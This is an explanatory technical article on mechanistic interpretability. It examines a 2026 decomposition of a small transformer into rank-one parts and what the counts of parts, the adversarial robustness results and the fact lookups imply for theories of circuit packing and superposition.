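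They do not want complete resistance to the adversary, because the packing constructions would not have it. Each inactive circuit in a packing adds a little noise to the active ones, and the total stays small because the signs are unrelated. A hundred contributions of size 1 typically add up to about 10, but an adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves a total of about 50 (own arithmetic). This changes the output, so the inactive circuits would count as needed, although the model makes no real use of them.

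Bushnaq and colleagues want the adversary to find systematic faults in a decomposition rather than exploit noise on a single input. When they evaluate a decomposition, the adversary must use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts. During training, it carries its values over from one batch to the next and adjusts them only three times per batch.

Packing more circuits into a model creates more interference for an adversary to exploit, which makes it harder to find parts that pass the test. The method therefore works least well on the kind of model that the constructions describe (own argument).

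### A language model in ten thousand parts

The 2026 decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues covers 24 matrices in a four-layer transformer trained on part of the Pile, a large collection of text. These matrices contain about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. Four of the six decomposed matrices in each layer belong to attention, which moves information between token positions, and the other two belong to the MLP. The MLP's "up" matrix maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to 3,072 neurons, and its "down" matrix maps their outputs back to the residual stream.

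The researchers allowed 38,912 parts. At the end of training, 9,972 were in use, meaning their average causal importance was above one in a million. On average, the model needed 205 parts at each token position, about 2 per cent of those in use. The four layers had 3,709, 848, 1,943 and 3,472 parts in use.

Bushnaq and colleagues used cross-entropy loss to test how well the parts reproduce the model. This loss falls as a model gives more probability to the correct next token. The original model's loss was 2.71. With all the parts at full strength it was 2.72, and with unneeded parts randomly weakened it was 2.84. With only the needed parts, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. The increase of 0.23 over the original model lowers the probability of the correct token by about a fifth on a typical prediction (own arithmetic).

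The researchers deliberately did not train for the last figure, which might look poor. A decomposition that is unfaithful to the model, such as the lookup table, can score almost perfectly on that measure, so a better figure would not have shown that the parts were more faithful.

The results against the adversary are a greater concern. The KL divergence from the original model's output was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimisation, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. A model that gave all 50,277 possible tokens equal probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8 (own arithmetic). So an adversary given enough steps can still destroy the output by changing only parts that are supposedly unneeded. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness, but they do not know how much a faithful decomposition should have.

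Many of the parts nevertheless have recognisable roles. One in the second attention layer responds to the word "it", and another to line breaks and the ends of texts. In the MLP of the third layer, several parts respond to the first character of an emoticon. The researchers changed the direction in which one of these parts writes, and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. They admit they picked an easy example. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

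### More parts than neurons?

If a weight matrix has clearly more parts than its layer has neurons, that would be a sign of packed circuits. A circuit with d neurons per layer adds a matrix of rank at most d to each of the large network's weight matrices, so it can contribute up to d parts to each. In the example network, 25,000 circuits with four neurons per layer would give up to 100,000 parts in the weight matrix of a layer with 10,000 neurons. If each circuit had its own neurons, that matrix could have at most 10,000 parts (own derivation).

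Bushnaq and colleagues give per-matrix counts only for the attention part of the second layer. I calculated the MLP figure below by subtracting those counts from the layer's total.

| Matrix | Width for comparison | Parts allowed | Parts in use, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP up | 3,072 neurons | 3,072 | 462 together with MLP down |
| MLP down | 3,072 neurons | 3,584 | 462 together with MLP up |
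| Attention query | 768 dimensions | 512 | 15 |
| Attention key | 768 dimensions | 512 | 48 |
| Attention value | 768 dimensions | 1,024 | 226 |
| Attention output | 768 dimensions | 1,024 | 97 |

Every matrix in this layer has far fewer parts than neurons or dimensions. But the layer may be unusual, because it has by far the fewest parts and the researchers suspect that its decomposition partly failed.

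In the third layer, the six matrices together have fewer parts than the MLP has neurons. The first and last layers have slightly more parts than neurons, but those parts are also spread over six matrices. In the first layer, the down matrix could have more parts than the MLP has neurons only if it had over 83 per cent of the layer's parts (own arithmetic).

The number of parts in use in the up matrices could not have exceeded the number of neurons, since that was the number allowed. But this limit does not seem to have kept the counts low. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition allowing half, twice and four times as many parts, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, this time counting parts that were active at least once per million tokens. Sparsity and reconstruction also hardly changed. Transcoders, which replace each MLP with a wider and sparser substitute, instead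 used nearly all the features they were given.

Bushnaq had already formed a similar impression of GPT-2 Small, writing in late 2025 that models like it rarely seemed to have more rank-one pieces than neurons in a layer, let alone the square of that number. He called the results very early and gave no counts. He expects much wider models to have more circuits relative to their neurons, but doubts that any current model comes close to the theoretical limit of about one circuit per weight. If he is right, current models contain far fewer circuits for researchers to understand than the capacity formulas allow.

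But a low count does not prove that a model has spare capacity. Specifying a rank-one part of an MLP matrix takes 3,839 independent numbers, and the matrix has about 2.4 million weights. If all those numbers mattered, the matrix could specify only about 614 unrelated parts. The 3,709 parts in the first layer take at least 7.2 million independent numbers, slightly more than the layer's 7.1 million weights. One circuit per weight is possible only if each circuit takes very little information to describe, for example because it connects a few neurons in a regular pattern (own derivation).

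Nearly all of this evidence comes from a small group. Bushnaq and Linsefors, who designed the corrected packing, also co-wrote the 2026 decomposition. Four of its authors, including Bushnaq, work at the interpretability company Goodfire, which also supported the test with rotation circuits. Their counts do not support heavy packing in real models, so there is little sign that their own theory biased the results. But the counts depend on one method, and researchers outside the group have not yet checked them.

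### Activity and independence in the trained model

The decomposition also gives a rough test of the two assumptions. The model needs 2 per cent of its parts at a time, which is sparse, but perhaps not sparse enough for a large gain. If every circuit were active 2.1 per cent of the time, the estimate for typical errors would allow at most about seven times as many circuits as would fit with dedicated neurons. If circuits could tolerate noise only up to a tenth of the signal, fewer would fit than with dedicated neurons (own arithmetic).

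However, how often the model needs a part varies widely around the average. Two parts in the second attention layer direct attention to recent tokens, and the model needs them at 97 and nearly 100 per cent of positions. Since some parts are needed almost always, many others must be needed much less than 2 per cent of the time. A model could give the mechanisms it uses almost constantly their own directions and put only the rarely used ones in superposition (own argument).

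In the cases that Bushnaq and colleagues traced, the mechanisms are not independent in the sense of the packing problem. For example, given the text "< u , v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket with a probability of 0.55. Attention in the second layer brings information about the opening bracket to the current position. That information helps trigger a query in the third layer that looks for an opening bracket again and retrieves more about it. The second step therefore depends partly on the first.

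### Why a part is not a circuit

A single circuit usually needs several rank-one parts. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) shows this in a small transformer with two attention layers, whose task was to find an earlier occurrence of a marker token and repeat the token after it. Using the random-removal method, Christensen and Smith recovered the expected two-step circuit in the query, key and value matrices. Five of the six matrices had one part each, but the last value matrix had eleven. They think it needs them because it must transmit which of 128 possible tokens was present, and one direction cannot carry that much information.

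The bracket prediction involves many more parts. Bushnaq and colleagues found that 14 were enough to make the prediction when everything else was removed, but that set failed completely once the adversary could switch other parts back on. For the same closing bracket predicted two tokens earlier, a search that included the adversary kept 162 parts.

The researchers grouped parts that the model tends to need at the same token position, in order to identify whole mechanisms. This method trades off the number of groups against their size, and they did not tune that trade-off carefully. It also cannot connect parts that work at different positions, though many attention circuits depend on such connections. The researchers seldom used the groups, because most parts made sense on their own. The number of complete circuits in the model is therefore unknown.

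Counting can also go wrong in the other direction, because one part may contain several circuits. If two mechanisms read different directions but write to the same one, their sum is

uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ,

which is again a single rank-one part. Bushnaq and colleagues give Gibson's ping pong network as an example. A small version has 64 circuits in layers of width 21, and the circuits form groups of eight that share their source or target neurons. The weights of each group add up to one rank-one matrix. A method that only tries to use few parts on each input would therefore stop at eight parts and never find the 64 circuits.

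They had also seen signs of this in their own decompositions, where some parts seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the activation was strongly positive or negative. The 2026 method therefore adds an extra penalty on frequent use. A part that the model needs half the time now incurs a larger total penalty than two parts that it needs a quarter of the time each. This makes the method more likely to separate such circuits, but does not guarantee it.

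### Memorised facts and shared machinery

Linsefors and Bushnaq suggest that many facts share mechanisms, which could explain how models remember so many facts if they contain few independent circuits. For example, a model does not need separate circuits to know that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and that the capital of France is Paris, because both lookups give the same answer. The lookups could use the same neurons and belong to one general mechanism for text that ends in "Paris". The researchers present this as speculation from work at a very early stage.

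Under the formula for adding parts, all lookups that write "Paris" along the same direction can combine into one part, however many phrases trigger them, which would reduce the count (own derivation). The hand-built network in *Challenge* likewise stores its facts without a separate circuit for each.

In the bracket example, when Bushnaq and colleagues removed the parts that write the third layer's attention output, the probability of a closing angle bracket fell from 0.55 to 0.02, while that of a closing round bracket rose from 0.08 to 0.28. The model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer identify the type, so it seems to combine shared machinery for closing brackets with more specific parts that choose the type.

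Christensen and Smith studied facts in GPT-2 Small by decomposing the model on only two sentences, which say that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and that Tiger Woods plays golf. Across the whole model, 96 parts were active. Two parts in the first MLP responded only to Bryant's name and one only to "Woods". Suppressing the directions for one name in the original model made the correct sport much less likely, with little effect on the other sentence. The link ran only from name to sport, because the edited model could still name Tiger Woods as golf's most famous athlete.

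These results suggest that a few directions early in the model can carry a particular fact, but they do not show how many such directions exist. A decomposition based on two sentences cannot distinguish a part used for one golfer from one used for many. When the data use so little of the model, the method can also build new computations out of the unused weights. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only some layers at a time during training, but they did not test their parts against an adversary.

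### Other explanations for the low counts

Linsefors and Bushnaq also suggest that circuits for memorised facts may be shallow. Errors would then build up over fewer layers, so more circuits could fit than in the rotation test. This would help explain how a model could hold many facts, but not why the decomposition finds so few parts. Even a one-layer circuit must add something to at least one matrix. It would go uncounted only if it shared a direction with other circuits (own argument).

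Correlated circuits are a better explanation. If two circuits are always active together and in the same proportion, one rank-one part can reproduce their joint effect on every input in the data (own derivation). The model would then contain more circuits than the count suggests, but not more independent circuits, which the capacity formulas count.

The method may also miss rare circuits. A part counts as in use only if its average importance exceeds one in a million. A circuit used once in ten million tokens falls below that threshold, even though it would come up about 1,300 times in the 13 billion tokens used to train the decomposition (own arithmetic). Memorised facts are the mechanisms most likely to be this rare. Missing some of them could explain part of the loss of accuracy when only the needed parts remain.

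The method also does not always find the same parts. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starting points and matched each part with the most similar one from another run. The average similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means identical, compared with 0.01 for untrained parts. They doubt that a network has a single correct decomposition. The number of parts in use is therefore better established than which parts they are.

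The evidence suggests that this small model handles its common tasks with a moderate number of mechanisms, many of them general or connected to one another. It provides much less information about rare facts, and no direct information about models thousands of times larger.

### How many neurons a mechanism uses

The constructions also predict that each mechanism in a heavily packed network uses few neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect something similar in language models. If two unrelated mechanisms change the inputs of the same neurons at the same time, they can spoil each other's results, so training should discourage such interactions.

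They checked this with a rough measure that combines how strongly two parts connect to the same MLP neurons with how often both are needed and strongly active at the same position. In the first layer, most pairs of parts interacted very little. Many of the strong interactions were within groups of related parts or involved a few parts that interacted with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions, which is one reason the researchers doubt its decomposition.

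This is weak support for sparse neuron use, because two parts that each connect to every neuron would still score low on the measure if the model rarely used them together (own argument).

Work that describes circuits in terms of neurons is closer to the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a paper from Transluce, an AI research organisation, which argues that circuits can be described with fewer neurons than researchers had thought. If a small set of neurons is enough to explain a behaviour, the mechanism behind it probably uses few neurons. But this would also be true of a model that gave each mechanism its own neurons, so evidence of packing must also show that unrelated circuits share some of those neurons (own argument).

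Weight-sparse transformers are less useful as a test because their training forces most weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. Small circuits in these models are partly a result of that constraint, so they do not show that ordinary training would produce sparse connections (own argument).

The decomposed model also differs from the packings in using the GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is nearly flat for strongly negative inputs but has a slope of one half at zero. A neuron whose input is near zero would therefore pass on small errors that a ReLU with a negative bias would erase. To suppress noise as the packings do, the model would have to keep the inputs to its idle neurons well below zero (own derivation). Researchers could check this by recording the inputs to neurons that belong only to unneeded parts.
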